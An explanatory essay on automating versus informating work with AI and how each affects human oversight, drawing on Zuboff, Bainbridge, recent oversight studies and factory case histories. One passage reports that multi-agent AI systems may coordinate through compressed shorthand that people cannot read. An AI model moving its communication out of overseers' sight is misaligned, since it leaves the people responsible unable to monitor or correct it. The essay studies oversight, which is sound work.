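# Automating or informating work with AI, and what each does to human oversight

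## What is the difference between automating and informating work?

An organisation can use the same computer system to automate work or to informate it. Automating means using the technology to do tasks or make judgements that people used to handle. Informating means using it to turn work into information that workers can see, question and learn from. Shoshana Zuboff of Harvard Business School coined the word "informate" in the 1980s, after watching mills, banks and offices replace hand controls and paper files with computer terminals. Employers now face the same choice with artificial intelligence (AI). It affects safety as well as the quality of jobs, because someone on the staff has to be able to tell when an AI system has gone wrong and fix it.

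The idea predates the term "informating". Zuboff (1981), in *Psychological and Organizational Implications of Computer-Mediated Work*, observed that information systems can "either serve or replace judgment" and that firms had seldom faced the choice openly. Managers tended to assume that the less a process depended on people, the better it would run. One airline pilot in the paper had become bored minding a control panel. At a bank, technologists installed a system to do analysts' routine credit calculations, but six months later none of the twenty analysts had used it because they thought calculating was part of their thinking.

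Zuboff turned these observations into a theory in a 1985 article and then a book, *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988). An ordinary machine only acts on its product, while a computer system also records the measurements it took, the settings it changed and the results. This record can let people see the whole of a process that they could previously see only in part. In her account, informating builds on automating, because a system has to handle the work before it can record it, so a firm cannot choose informating instead of computerising. Managers choose which capacity to develop by deciding whether operators get the data, whether anyone teaches them to interpret it, and whether they may act on what they find.

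The data accumulate even if nobody makes that choice, and Zuboff uses "informating" loosely enough to include this by-product. The stricter sense matters more for catching failures, because operators can't learn anything from a database that only head office can open.

### Two kinds of skill

Computerised work also changes the skills a worker needs. Zuboff called the older kind action-centred skill. Steinmetz (2022), who applies the theory to criminology in *Crime in the Age of the Smart Machine*, describes it as reading physical cues and responding with physical action. Workers can rarely put this knowledge into words or use it away from where the work happens. A papermaker who judges pulp by its feel has this kind of skill.

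Intellective skill is the ability to understand and run a process by reasoning from data about it. Zuboff divided it into abstraction, explicit inference and procedural reasoning. Suppose a temperature reading on a screen starts to climb. The operator needs abstraction to know which part of the plant the reading refers to, explicit inference to connect the rise with a falling flow rate and suspect a blockage, and procedural reasoning to check for one in a sensible order. With long practice this reasoning becomes second nature, a stage Zuboff called intellective mastery.

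Zuboff thought workers were unlikely to develop critical judgement at the screen if a new system merely made their old know-how unnecessary; somebody has to retrain them. The Los Angeles Times' reviewer of *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) found even this too hopeful, objecting that Zuboff undervalued implicit, personal knowledge and the human need to deal with others face to face. Zuboff's own interviews give the objection some support. In the 1981 paper, a bank manager remarked that new staff, who had never seen the manual procedures, did not understand the processes behind their terminals. If reading a screen well depends partly on remembering the work it represents, the next generation of operators may find it harder than the first, because they never did that work.

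### Zuboff's three dilemmas

Zuboff's book does not set out its theory in one place. The most careful attempt to extract it is *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?* (Burton-Jones, 2014). Burton-Jones had two research assistants code the text for six months, asked two more readers to check the result, and showed it to Zuboff. In this reconstruction, an organisation that computerises faces three dilemmas, each of which contributes to the next.

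The dilemma of knowledge arises because workers who knew a process through their senses must now understand it through symbols. They ask what a number means and whether they can trust it, and many become apprehensive. In response, some of Zuboff's workers concentrated harder and built new skills, while others found it simpler to ignore the data.

Knowledge gives workers power, which creates a dilemma of authority. An operator with good data may come to understand the plant better than the manager does. Managers who feel threatened can fall back on using the technology to automate work and restrict what workers learn from it. One worker told Zuboff that management was afraid to let operators learn too much about how the system ran.

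The system still produces data, which leads to the dilemma of technique, Zuboff's term for the practical means of control. Managers who do not want to share the data for learning can still use it for surveillance, and workers then defend themselves. Foremen in the book manipulated the figures their superiors would see, and bill collectors in the 1981 paper entered work they had not done, so management saw high productivity without matching revenues. This part of the theory bears most directly on oversight, because a record that people have learned to fear stops being reliable, and anyone who uses it to spot a failure will be relying on false data.

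Zuboff's theory rests on years of close fieldwork, which counts for a good deal, but Burton-Jones found that nobody had tested it. Of 186 articles that cited the book in nine leading information-systems journals, only 33 engaged with its ideas in any detail. The theory is also partly a call to action. Burton-Jones describes it as idealistic about what the technology could do for workers and critical of the tendency of people in power to put their power first. Zuboff wanted managers to choose the informating path and thought that competition might force them to, but conceded that automating is likely to be the more feasible strategy where a business has little need to learn or innovate. Evidence against her hope for informating would not refute her account of the dilemmas. Two decades on, in an essay quoted on Zuboff's website, the information-systems scholar Jannis Kallinikos judged that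 time had to some degree supported the gloomier predictions. Zuboff (2015), in *Big other*, likewise stressed that authority and power always shape who gets to learn from the data and who decides.

### From terminals to AI

Jarrahi's *In the Age of the Smart Artificial Intelligence* applies the distinction to machine learning. Jarrahi argues that AI can informate by finding patterns in large bodies of data that no person had noticed and by giving workers a wider view of the organisation. But AI can also leave workers less informed. Older programs had explicit rules that a specialist could read, whereas a neural network's behaviour comes from millions of numerical connections, and even its developers may be unable to explain a given result. A neural network therefore does not automatically produce the readable account of what it did that Zuboff could take for granted. Workers may then simply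 carry out the system's directives, a habit that Jarrahi calls cognitive complacency.

Jarrahi wrote before today's AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) and defended informating partly because machines rarely replace a whole process. That argument is much less convincing now. The distinction between automating and informating doesn't depend on it, since a firm can have reasons to keep its people informed about work that a machine can do alone.

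ENEOS Materials automated work at a chemical plant in Japan by having AI control a distillation column, a tall vessel that separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. The plant's conventional control software could not cope with changes in the weather, as Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* explains, and one aim of the new project was to reduce the operators' workload. Yokogawa (2023), the control-systems company that supplied the AI, announced that ENEOS had officially adopted it after it had controlled the column for almost a year. The engineers first built a simulator of the column from plant data, so that the algorithm would not have to learn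 on the real column. An informating project could have started from the same simulator but used it to show the operators where the level would go if they left the valves alone and what would happen if they opened one. The operators would then have set the valves themselves.

In a clinic, automating software might read a chest X-ray and mark it normal without a radiologist looking at it. Informating software would line up the patient's earlier scans, measure how a shadow has changed between them, and leave the reading to the radiologist.

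*Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) opens with an example of automating work on a software team. Mark, an engineering director, gave ChatGPT his unit tests (small checks that a piece of code works), a chore he dreaded, and had it help build the visible part of an app, which was not his specialty. He would be informating the work if he instead asked the same model to trace how the app handles a failed payment and point out the lines responsible, then wrote the repair himself.

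Armstrong and Shah studied more than twenty companies and found workers moving from doing tasks to supervising them. Some of these supervisors do tedious reviews of machine-written content, while others interpret information and troubleshoot. Both would formally count as a "human in the loop". Employers had wide discretion over which kind of job they created. The study is about job quality and did not measure which kind of supervisor catches more errors.

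### Three things a worker might need to see

Legibility is how well a worker can see and understand what a process or an AI system is doing. People who call for "transparent AI" often don't distinguish between three things that can be legible: the work process, the AI's output with its uncertainty, and the AI's own steps.

At the distillation column, the work process is the liquid, the steam and the valves, and how they affect one another. The output is the valve setting that the algorithm recommends or applies, and its uncertainty is how likely that setting is to be wrong. The steps are the computation that led from the sensor readings to the setting. An operator could have excellent displays of the column but no insight into the algorithm, or could receive a clear explanation of every valve movement but be unable to judge it because they never learned how the column behaves.

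Zuboff was mostly concerned with the work process, whereas the technical remedies Jarrahi lists, such as methods for identifying which inputs most influenced a prediction, explain outputs. These remedies would not teach a loan officer how lending works. Jarrahi repeats Zuboff's observation that bank staff who depend on a system with banking procedures built into it are likely to understand less of the business.

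An AI's steps have become harder to follow now that agents work with other agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that such agents may coordinate through compressed signals and shorthand, which are hard for people to read for the same reasons they are efficient. It leaves open whether every action and its reasoning must stay legible, or whether tools that interpret the traces, or separate records written for human readers, would be enough. A separate record would help only if it matched what the agents had done.

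### The four stages of automation

Engineers also describe automation by which functions a machine takes over, and to what extent. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed four classes of function: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Experimenters have since used this scale to study how people cope when automation fails. The controller at ENEOS performs all four functions.

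The early stages don't correspond neatly to informating, or the late ones to automating. A tool that marks suspicious tissue on a screen while a doctor examines a patient supplies information and leaves the action to the doctor, but it also takes over part of the looking, a skill the doctor keeps up by using it. Conversely, a controller that moves the valves itself can run beside a display that lets operators follow its behaviour and practise predicting its next move.

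Zuboff had already met this difficulty in 1981. A regional bank auditor who had once travelled to the branches to talk to people and examine the books now received the figures on a terminal. The machine had taken over only the gathering of information, and the auditor still made every judgement, but complained of having to picture the system with "nothing before you but numbers". The four stages record who performs each step, which does not determine how well the worker understands the work afterwards, and that understanding is what informating concerns. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study human factors in complex systems, also agree with a fellow researcher that models like the four-stage scale may not describe how operators of such systems behave.

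### Augmentation and oversight capacity

Informating also differs from "augmentation", the word now usually contrasted with automation, as in the subtitle of *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025). Jarrahi uses "augmentation" for AI that amplifies people's intellectual powers, which is close to what Zuboff meant by informating. Used more loosely, the word covers any tool that keeps a person in the job and raises output, which is a much weaker condition. The system that the bill collectors were given in 1981 would meet it. It put each account on the screen, and their recorded output rose because they could get through far more accounts. But it also assigned the accounts at random, and the collectors' grasp of the work shrank because, they said, they could no longer get to know any account in depth. A programmer who accepts AI-written code at twice the old pace without reading it closely is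 in much the same position.

Oversight capacity, rather than output, is therefore the measure that matters for AI failures. It is an organisation's ability to notice an AI failure, work out what went wrong and correct it in time. It depends on what particular people know, what they can see and what they have the authority to stop, so a firm may assign a reviewer to every AI decision and still have very little oversight capacity.

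*Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) defines human oversight similarly, as a capacity to monitor, interpret and intervene that goes beyond procedural checkpoints. Interpreting usually requires knowledge of the field, which is why, as *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes, overseers are typically domain experts or people specially trained to detect AI failures. Even an expert may not oversee carefully. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) warns that a user may keep prompting, reviewing and approving an agent's actions while paying only superficial attention to the details that need human judgement. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing itself erodes the abilities it requires. If that is right, a firm that automates a task and keeps its experienced staff as overseers can rely on their skill only for as long as it lasts without practice.

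## What does it take to notice and correct a failing AI?

Correcting a failing AI takes a chain of steps, and an organisation can do most of them well and still fail. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a loop in which people monitor a system, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene. It helps to split monitoring into two steps and add one after the repair, which makes six: attend, detect, diagnose, decide, act, and feed the lesson back.

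Suppose an AI controls a distillation column like the one at ENEOS, and a sensor starts to report a lower liquid level than the true one, so the AI lets liquid build up. An operator first needs free time to attend to the column and a display that shows more than the faulty reading. To detect the problem, the operator must know what normal operation looks like well enough to notice that the flows don't match the reported level. Diagnosis takes longer because the fault could lie in the sensor, a valve or the AI, and telling them apart requires knowledge of the process and a record of what the AI did. The operator then needs the authority to take over, some idea of the harm a mistaken intervention would do, and enough skill to bring the level down by hand before the column floods. Afterwards, somebody has to report the fault to people who have the budget and permission to fix it, or it will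 recur on the next shift.

Small weaknesses compound along such a chain. An operator who had a 90% chance of getting each of the first five steps right, independently of the others, would correct only about 59% of faults.

*Looks Fine to Me* offers some evidence on where oversight fails. In its main experiment, 36 people completed short programming tasks with a coding agent. Some of the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. The instructions warned that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code, but participants fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 tasks that had one (39%). In many of the other tasks, they looked at the code but made only generic checks, ran tests that could not expose the defect, or misread evidence of it. In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants missed the defect and rated their confidence, they gave it four or five out of five, and people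 that confident are unlikely to ask for help.

Attention also faded quickly in the experiment. People caught half of the hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one in eleven when a single correct task came in between. Only six people faced the second sequence, so the true drop could be much smaller. Participants also spent longer on tasks where they resolved the defect (10.8 minutes on average) than on those where they missed it (5.8 minutes), though some of the extra time presumably went into the repair.

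An AI's accuracy is a poor guide to how much human review it will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

### Holding the power to override without being able to use it

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets four conditions for an effective overseer. The person needs causal power (a way to change what the system does or its effects), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation and how to remedy it), self-control (including the ability to stay attentive), and intentions that fit the role. An organisation can grant some causal power by changing a job description, but the other conditions take more work.

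A bank might authorise a loan officer to overturn any AI decision, but allow only ninety seconds per case, show the officer a score without the applicant's documents, and set a daily target. The officer would review every loan but could seldom find a reason to object, and would lose time by looking for one. Gaube and colleagues call this an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. They found another version of the problem when they tried their framework on a hiring process, where the employer had formally named two overseers and each might leave the checking to the other.

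Even the overseer's causal power may be fake. Sterz and colleagues give the examples of a stop button that does not work and a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default. These "pseudo-options" are fairly easy to discover, because someone can press the button and see what happens. It is harder to discover that a reviewer has lost the necessary knowledge they had five years ago.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

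The classic explanation of how that knowledge disappears comes from *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper on process plants and flight decks by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. According to a tribute by Strauch (2017), the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island had led managers, designers and regulators to call for removing human operators from such systems. Bainbridge argued that automation could make the operator's job harder and more important.

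A designer who regards operators as unreliable automates whatever can be automated and leaves them an arbitrary collection of tasks, including the ones the designer could not work out how to automate. Operators also have to cope with designers' mistakes.

Handling these cases takes skill that the operators no longer practise. Bainbridge noted that experienced operators bring a process to a new level smoothly and with few adjustments, while beginners overshoot and swing around the target. An expert who has spent years watching the automatic controls may now perform like a beginner. If the readings swing after this person takes over, it is hard to tell whether the plant is faulty or the last correction was clumsy. Operators also usually take over because something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal running does.

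Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, so Bainbridge expected little from classroom teaching without practice. She reported some concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

An operator who only watches also loses track of what the plant is doing now. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room up to half an hour before a shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to take over in an emergency can't do that.

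Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. An alarm can alert them to a problem, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A good automatic controller may even hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

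Bainbridge's next point applies most directly to AI. A firm installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. If the computer works faster and takes more factors into account, the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this kind of checking "an impossible task". That is a fair description when a proper check would mean doing the work again, as with many diagnoses and forecasts. It is too strong as a general rule, because some work is much easier to check than to do. For example, it takes only a moment to confirm that a proposed meeting doesn't clash with anything in the diary.

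Automation leaves operators with a boring job that carries heavy responsibility and gives them little chance to build the skills for it. At one plant Bainbridge knew of, managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. The paper's final irony is that the most successful automated systems may require the greatest investment in training, because operators rarely need to step in.

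Bainbridge relied on existing research rather than a new experiment, but related findings support much of the argument. Strauch cites work by Wickens and Kessel, who found that people controlling a system by hand detected its failures better than people monitoring an automated one. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes a study in which people noticed more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the work themselves. Bainbridge's point about manual skill has held up less well. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, report that automation leaves pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakens their ability to follow the situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. This is a concern for people who oversee AI in offices, because they use those same abilities.

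*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out that agents produce plans and intermediate results faster than a user can review them, and that frequent permission requests lead to "approval fatigue".

### Counting the errors that escape

Better AI reduces the number of errors that people have to catch, but it may also make them worse at catching the rest. A simple formula combines the two effects:

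escaped errors = decisions × AI error rate × (1 − catch rate)

In a hypothetical case, an AI makes 10,000 decisions and gets 2% of them wrong, which is 200 errors. Staff catch 80% of these and miss 40. A new version gets only 1% wrong, but the staff are now less practised or less watchful and catch 60% of the 100 errors. They still miss 40, or 0.4% of all decisions, so halving the AI's error rate has not improved safety.

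The firm's managers would probably think the new version did less harm, because staff logged only 60 errors under it, compared with 160 under the old one. Logged errors fell by more than 60% while the harm stayed the same. A firm can't see this without separately measuring the share of errors staff catch, for example by mixing in cases to which it already knows the answer.

The catch rate can fall even if nobody loses any skill, because people tend to overlook rare things. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous ones. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports a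 similar pattern in a game where players had to find illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Neither group was checking an AI's work, so the percentages may not carry over, but the effect is still worrying for anyone who reviews a system that rarely makes mistakes.

Firms can help workers catch rare problems by including more of them in test cases with feedback. In a field experiment on a platform for labelling medical images, Epping and colleagues raised the share of cancerous cells to 50% in the test images on which workers got feedback, while keeping it at 20% in the real work. The workers then missed fewer cancerous cells. Bainbridge had warned against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Test cases avoid this problem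 because they don't make the AI less reliable.

### Skill as a stock

In *Looks Fine to Me*, self-rated Python beginners resolved 16.7% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. Only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part, so these figures are rough. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which suggests that skill in the work itself matters more than familiarity with the tool.

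An organisation's skill behaves like a stock, such as water in a tank. Practice adds to it, and so do recruits who learn the work, while disuse and departures drain it:

skill next year = skill this year + practice + recruits − disuse − departures

Suppose a department has 40 capable reviewers. Each year, four leave and four juniors qualify. Then an AI takes over the routine cases juniors used to learn on, and only one junior a year qualifies. After five years, the department has 25 capable reviewers, even though no reviewer has lost any skill.

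*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a person's skill as a number from 0 to 1 that grows with practice and decays with delegation. If the person always delegates the same share *p* of tasks to an AI, skill settles at (1 − *p*) / (1 − *p* + Δ*p*), where Δ sets the strength of the decay. With Δ at 2, delegating a fifth of the tasks leaves skill at 0.67, and delegating half leaves it at 0.33.

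Skill loss gets worse if people delegate more whenever the AI outperforms them, because lower skill leads to more delegation, which lowers skill further. Huang and Vishnoi show that a model with this feedback has two stable outcomes, full skill with no delegation and no skill with complete delegation. A small difference in initial skill or habit can determine which one a person reaches, and a more capable AI widens the range of starting points that end in lost skill. Results may improve for a while as skill declines, so the person gets no warning. The model is meant to show the general pattern and has not been fitted to real workers, whose skill is unlikely to reach either extreme.

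Three problems are easy to confuse, partly because all of them reduce the share of AI errors that people catch. Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. It can affect anyone, including an expert on the first day with a new system. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots had error rates of around 55% even though they had the information they needed to check.

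Deskilling is the loss of a skill people once had, usually over months or years of disuse. Researchers have looked for it among doctors. *AI as Teammate* (2026) links it to automation bias. Each decision to rely on the machine may be reasonable, but together these decisions take away people's practice. The paper also calls deskilling the most visible of the skill problems it discusses, because performance falls below an earlier level. The decline is visible only where somebody still tests people without the AI.

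Never-skilling affects newcomers who never learn the work themselves, and an organisation may not notice until its experienced staff have gone. Newcomers have no earlier skill level to compare with, so their scores show no drop. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) warns that the gap can stay invisible until a new kind of problem requires judgement that nobody in the organisation has had to develop. Returning to old practice can help a deskilled expert, but a newcomer needs an apprenticeship.

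### What the organisation has to know

A firm can employ skilled people and still be unable to correct its AI, because the steps of oversight often fall to different people. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist overrides a wrong result for one patient, a clinical safety officer notices the same error across many patients, a committee limits the tool to certain groups, and a clinical lead reports the fault to the vendor. For this to work, the radiologist has to know whom to tell, and the officer needs records that connect the cases. If the radiologist corrects each report without telling anyone, the AI will keep making the same mistake, and a less careful colleague may miss it.

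In *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, Rousse and Scapini (2026) treat this kind of coordination as part of expertise. They draw on an older theory of organisations as networks of requests and promises, in which a competent person knows how to listen for what is needed, make commitments and answer for them when things go wrong. Experts who change employers keep most of their technical knowledge but have to rebuild their working relationships. Rousse and Scapini also worry that AI is eroding the entry-level jobs in which people have traditionally developed their judgement. These jobs supply the juniors in the stock model, and newcomers also learn who knows what by doing them.

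Adding reviewers does not always make up for the lack of better ones. Epping and colleagues found that taking the majority view of seven people usually reduced errors but increased misses when only 10% of the cells were cancerous. If three reviewers each have an independent 40% chance of spotting an error, a majority will spot it only 35% of the time. Letting any single objection stop the process would raise that to 78% but cause more false alarms. Real reviewers who share the same habits and see the same screen would do less well, because they tend to miss the same errors.

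### When errors are rare enough

Someone could accept all this and still think the loss of skill is worthwhile. People also worried about earlier tools, but Margondai and colleagues cite reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies which found that calculators improved students' skills. AI that drafts and reasons may or may not follow the same pattern. Even if skill does decline, people may still be safer than they were with skilled overseers and a worse machine, provided the AI makes few enough errors.

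The formula supports this view. In the illustrative example, staff caught four out of five errors, but the errors they missed still made up 0.4% of all decisions. An AI that got fewer than 0.4% of decisions wrong would let fewer errors through even if nobody checked it.

Reviewers also make mistakes, which the formula leaves out. Suppose they wrongly overturn 0.5% of the AI's correct decisions and catch 60% of its errors. With an AI error rate of 1%, they remove 60 errors in 10,000 decisions and add about 50. At an error rate of 0.5%, they remove 30 and still add about 50, so the firm would do better without this kind of review. Bainbridge also recommended automatic shutdown over human intervention where a process is simple and cheap to stop.

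*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) accepts part of the argument. In its economic model of training, a more reliable AI reduces the need for a human fallback but also changes the opportunities to learn. A firm still needs that fallback when the AI is unavailable or a case falls outside its range. The formula also treats all errors as equal, but one fault in a widely used system can repeat across thousands of decisions before anyone notices. An update can also change an AI's reliability overnight, while people need years to rebuild a skill.

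The firm also has to know that its AI's error rate is below 0.4%. If experts examined 750 randomly chosen decisions and found no errors, the firm could be about 95% confident of that, provided that the experts would have recognised every error. If they would have recognised only 60% of errors, the firm could be equally confident only that the rate was below about 0.67%, so it could still be higher than the 0.4% that escaped under the old arrangement. Checking a sample takes far fewer people than reviewing every decision, but they have to be skilled enough to recognise the errors.

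## What happened to workers' knowledge when factories were computerised?

Bainbridge worried that automated plants were still relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand. Zuboff watched some of those people switch from manual to computerised work. Three of the eight workplaces in her book *In the Age of the Smart Machine* were pulp mills, which turn wood into the wet fibre that becomes paper. In all three, operators had begun to monitor and control the pulp through computers.

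In Zuboff's view, operators in the older kind of mill learned to judge pulp by its feel or smell through analogy, without having to reason it out. After years of handling good pulp, they recognised a bad batch because it differed from the others. Zuboff's historical example is James J. Davis, a future US Secretary of Labor, who learned to work molten iron as his father's helper in a Pennsylvania foundry. None of the men had studied the chemistry, and they learned by "standing with our faces in the scorching heat".

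Managers called this know-how the "art" of running a plant, and it worked well until the equipment changed. Unwritten know-how is hard to put into a training course, and engineers who design a new control system may not realise what they are leaving out.

### From the mill floor to the control room

In the new control room at the mill Zuboff called Piney Wood, workers felt, in her phrase, "robbed of one's senses and plunged into darkness". The room, with its carpet and swivel chairs, must have been a more comfortable place to work, but the workers didn't know what the numbers on the screens meant, and they were often unsure what they themselves had just done. Someone turning a valve by hand can feel it resist and hear the flow in the pipe change, but a keystroke only gave the operators another number, so they kept wondering whether anything had happened.

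Workers regained some of their lost contact with the factory floor. According to Management Today's *I wouldn’t bank on IT* (1988), they used closed-circuit television to watch the floors they once walked, and trained themselves to picture what the symbols on their screens stood for. One engineer explained that a dash on the screen had to bring to mind a room 25 feet square and 24 feet high, full of pulp.

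Once operators could match symbols to the things they represented, many began using the data to learn things they could never have learned through their senses. Somebody standing beside a tank can smell what is in it, but can't sense how its level has followed the temperature of another vessel over the past six hours. On a screen, an operator can look for such a pattern and ask what causes it. Zuboff found that operators often had to pool their interpretations, which meant explaining their reasoning to each other much more than the old skills had required.

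Many operators distrusted the data at first. Some distrust helps people catch failures, provided they have another way to check. A bank analyst in Zuboff's 1981 paper trusted the computer so little that she reworked most of its calculations by hand, and her reports took almost twice as long. An operator shut in a control room may have no other way to check the data. Zuboff also observes that people struggle to challenge information if they don't know how a system produced it and have no experience of their own to compare it with.

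Other operators stopped questioning the screen, or stopped looking at it. Some had asked for higher pay to match their new responsibilities and felt that management had broken an understanding with them. They gave up some of their formal tasks. Zuboff remarked that earlier generations had smashed machines, but these workers could ignore the data. In a passage quoted by Burton-Jones, she attributes one disappointing performance to "sins of omission", meaning that the operators had made few outright mistakes but would not notice, explore or experiment. This failure is hard to spot from outside, because inattentive and attentive operators look much the same while the plant runs well.

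The trouble was worst at the most advanced mill. According to Management Today, operators there lost concentration to the point that managers told them to write logs of their work, although the computer already kept a record. Bainbridge had warned five years earlier that writing logs was unlikely to help.

Managers could also use the data to watch the operators. One mill's system gave managers an overview of operators' performance. Management Today counts this system as an improvement because it prevented arbitrary punishments. The operators wondered whether it would make the mill fairer or unbearable. One worker in the book said that if management insisted on access, "we'll just make sure it doesn't work".

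### Tiger Creek

The mill that Zuboff called Tiger Creek let operators see more than the other mills did. It introduced an Expense Tracking System that showed production costs on screen. Operators had always had a rough idea of what their choices cost, but now they could compare the figures as they worked. According to the economist Michael Perelman, who retells the episode from Zuboff's book, operators used the figures to make very profitable changes to the process.

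It is less clear what happened next. Perelman writes that management, horrified, quickly cut off the workers' access. The passages Burton-Jones quotes from the book describe a more gradual change. Managers resisted giving operators responsibility for the cost system and took over work that operators had been doing on it. One operator explained that managers had "a bigger job security problem" because, unlike the operators, they had no union. Managers also became enthusiastic about a system with automated controls, which Zuboff read as a sign of how often they felt thwarted in directing their subordinates. The safest reading is that managers took back the work of interpreting and acting on the data. It is uncertain whether they also switched off the operators' screens, but this matters less than it might seem, because operators who can see a figure but not act on it have little reason to keep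 studying it.

Zuboff saw a vicious circle here. Managers limit what workers may decide because they doubt the workers are clever enough. Workers then withdraw, learn less and become less capable, until after a few years they really can't be trusted with those decisions and tighter control looks justified.

Management Today's reviewer doubted that managers' insecurity explained so much, and thought Zuboff had neglected the need to make a profit. That is a fair complaint about the book as a whole, which says little about the markets its companies faced, but it fits Tiger Creek badly. If Perelman is right about the savings, the managers there were interfering with something that made money. They may have expected automated controls to make more, but the accounts give no figures for either.

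The evidence from Tiger Creek is also about costs, and only indirectly about catching faults. An unexplained rise in steam or chemical use can be the first sign that something has broken, but nobody recorded whether the operators found more faults while they had the cost data, or fewer afterwards.

### An enzyme plant that kept the data open

*A Case History of Organizational Change* (Hettenhaus, 1991) describes how an enzyme plant in Kingstree, South Carolina, used computers to give operators more information. Until 1984, only management had information about costs, customers and technical matters, and operators followed directions from shift supervisors. In 1985, the company linked the laboratory, production and accounting departments by computer. Operators could then quickly see how much material had gone into and come out of each stage of the process, so they could spot a loss while there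 was still time to act.

The network also stored every change to the operating procedure and the reason for it. When a batch went wrong, the team called it an "unusual incident", met to analyse the problem and chose a remedy. Former supervisors became instructors, and their first courses covered why the plant worked the way it did. Kingstree had worked on the detection, diagnosis, authority and feedback parts of the oversight chain at once.

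When the company planned a central control room in 1987, it had operators rotate between "inside" and "outside" posts rather than dividing them into people who watched screens and people who handled equipment. Each team had both kinds of operator, and at least two people were qualified for every post. The inside operator looked for deviations on the console and coordinated the shift, but was not the others' boss. The outside operators checked things the console didn't show, such as the oil temperature of compressors and the water in the cooling towers. They were supposed to spend a third of their time on routine checks, a third on the work of each batch, and a third on breaks, exceptions and thinking.

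By the end of 1985, process performance was 40% above its 1984 level. Hettenhaus attributes this mainly to rapid feedback to better-trained operators, who noticed deviations earlier and corrected them faster and more accurately. This is close to a claim about the catch rate, but no count of deviations supports it. The company had also changed the shift schedule, training, supervision and the basis for layoffs within about two years, and there was no comparison plant, so the whole 40% can't be attributed to the computer network.

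About 15% of the operators left after the change because they found the responsibility, or the lack of direct supervision, too difficult. Around half of those who left had been excellent performers under the old system. Production teams also shrank, from ten people in 1985 to six in 1989. A plant can give its operators more knowledge and still lose a good deal of know-how, along with some of the extra staff it might want in an emergency.

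### Does reading the screen depend on having done the work?

Rotation at Kingstree kept control-room operators in touch with the equipment. If Zuboff was right that data could support a new kind of mastery, this contact might matter less as operators got used to their screens. The Swedish researcher Maja-Lisa Perby, who also studied pulp production, disagreed, as *Handling the unexpected* (Nilsson, 1998) describes. Perby argued that the confusion Zuboff saw was typical only of the period just after automation, and that in the long run operators learned to re-establish contact with the physical plant. They had to "see through" the screen to the factory floor, especially to tell a real disturbance from a false reading caused by faulty hardware, which was hard to learn without knowing the plant itself.

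Nilsson studied this question at Chemitech, a small chemical factory in the Swedish village of Perstorp. Two of its nine reactor systems were fully automated, two were partly automated and the other five were manual. Sixteen operators rotated among the systems in three-week periods. Many of the reactions gave off heat and needed close supervision.

The written instructions made the job look simple, but they left out a lot. One step was "vacuum cooling", which means lowering the pressure in the reactor to bring down the temperature. Operators did this by adjusting a valve while listening to the reactor and glancing between two meters. Notes stuck to each reactor gave approximate settings, but the right moment to start depended on the weather, because the cooling water came from a creek, and on which other reactors were drawing from the same supply. On hot days, operators also took a step that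 wasn't in the instructions. They prepared a reserve of vacuum in a neighbouring vessel so that they could cut the pressure quickly if a reaction became dangerous.

Experienced operators also corrected the company laboratory's mistakes. The laboratory developed new products in volumes of a few litres, and operators regularly found flaws in its instructions when the factory made the products in volumes often a thousand times larger. A new operator could run one reactor after a few weeks but needed several years to handle most products on all of them.

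Chemitech planned to automate every reactor, but its operators still needed manual skills. If the power or the compressed air failed, a backup supply ran for a limited time, during which operators had to bring each reaction to a stable state by hand. Nilsson interviewed eleven of the sixteen operators. Eight said they needed to know more about what to do in an emergency, six wanted to understand the backup system better, and three had trouble finding their way around the factory. These operators still ran manual reactors in most rotations. Nilsson expected future recruits, with little manual practice, to have less chance to learn, and feared that accidents would become more likely.

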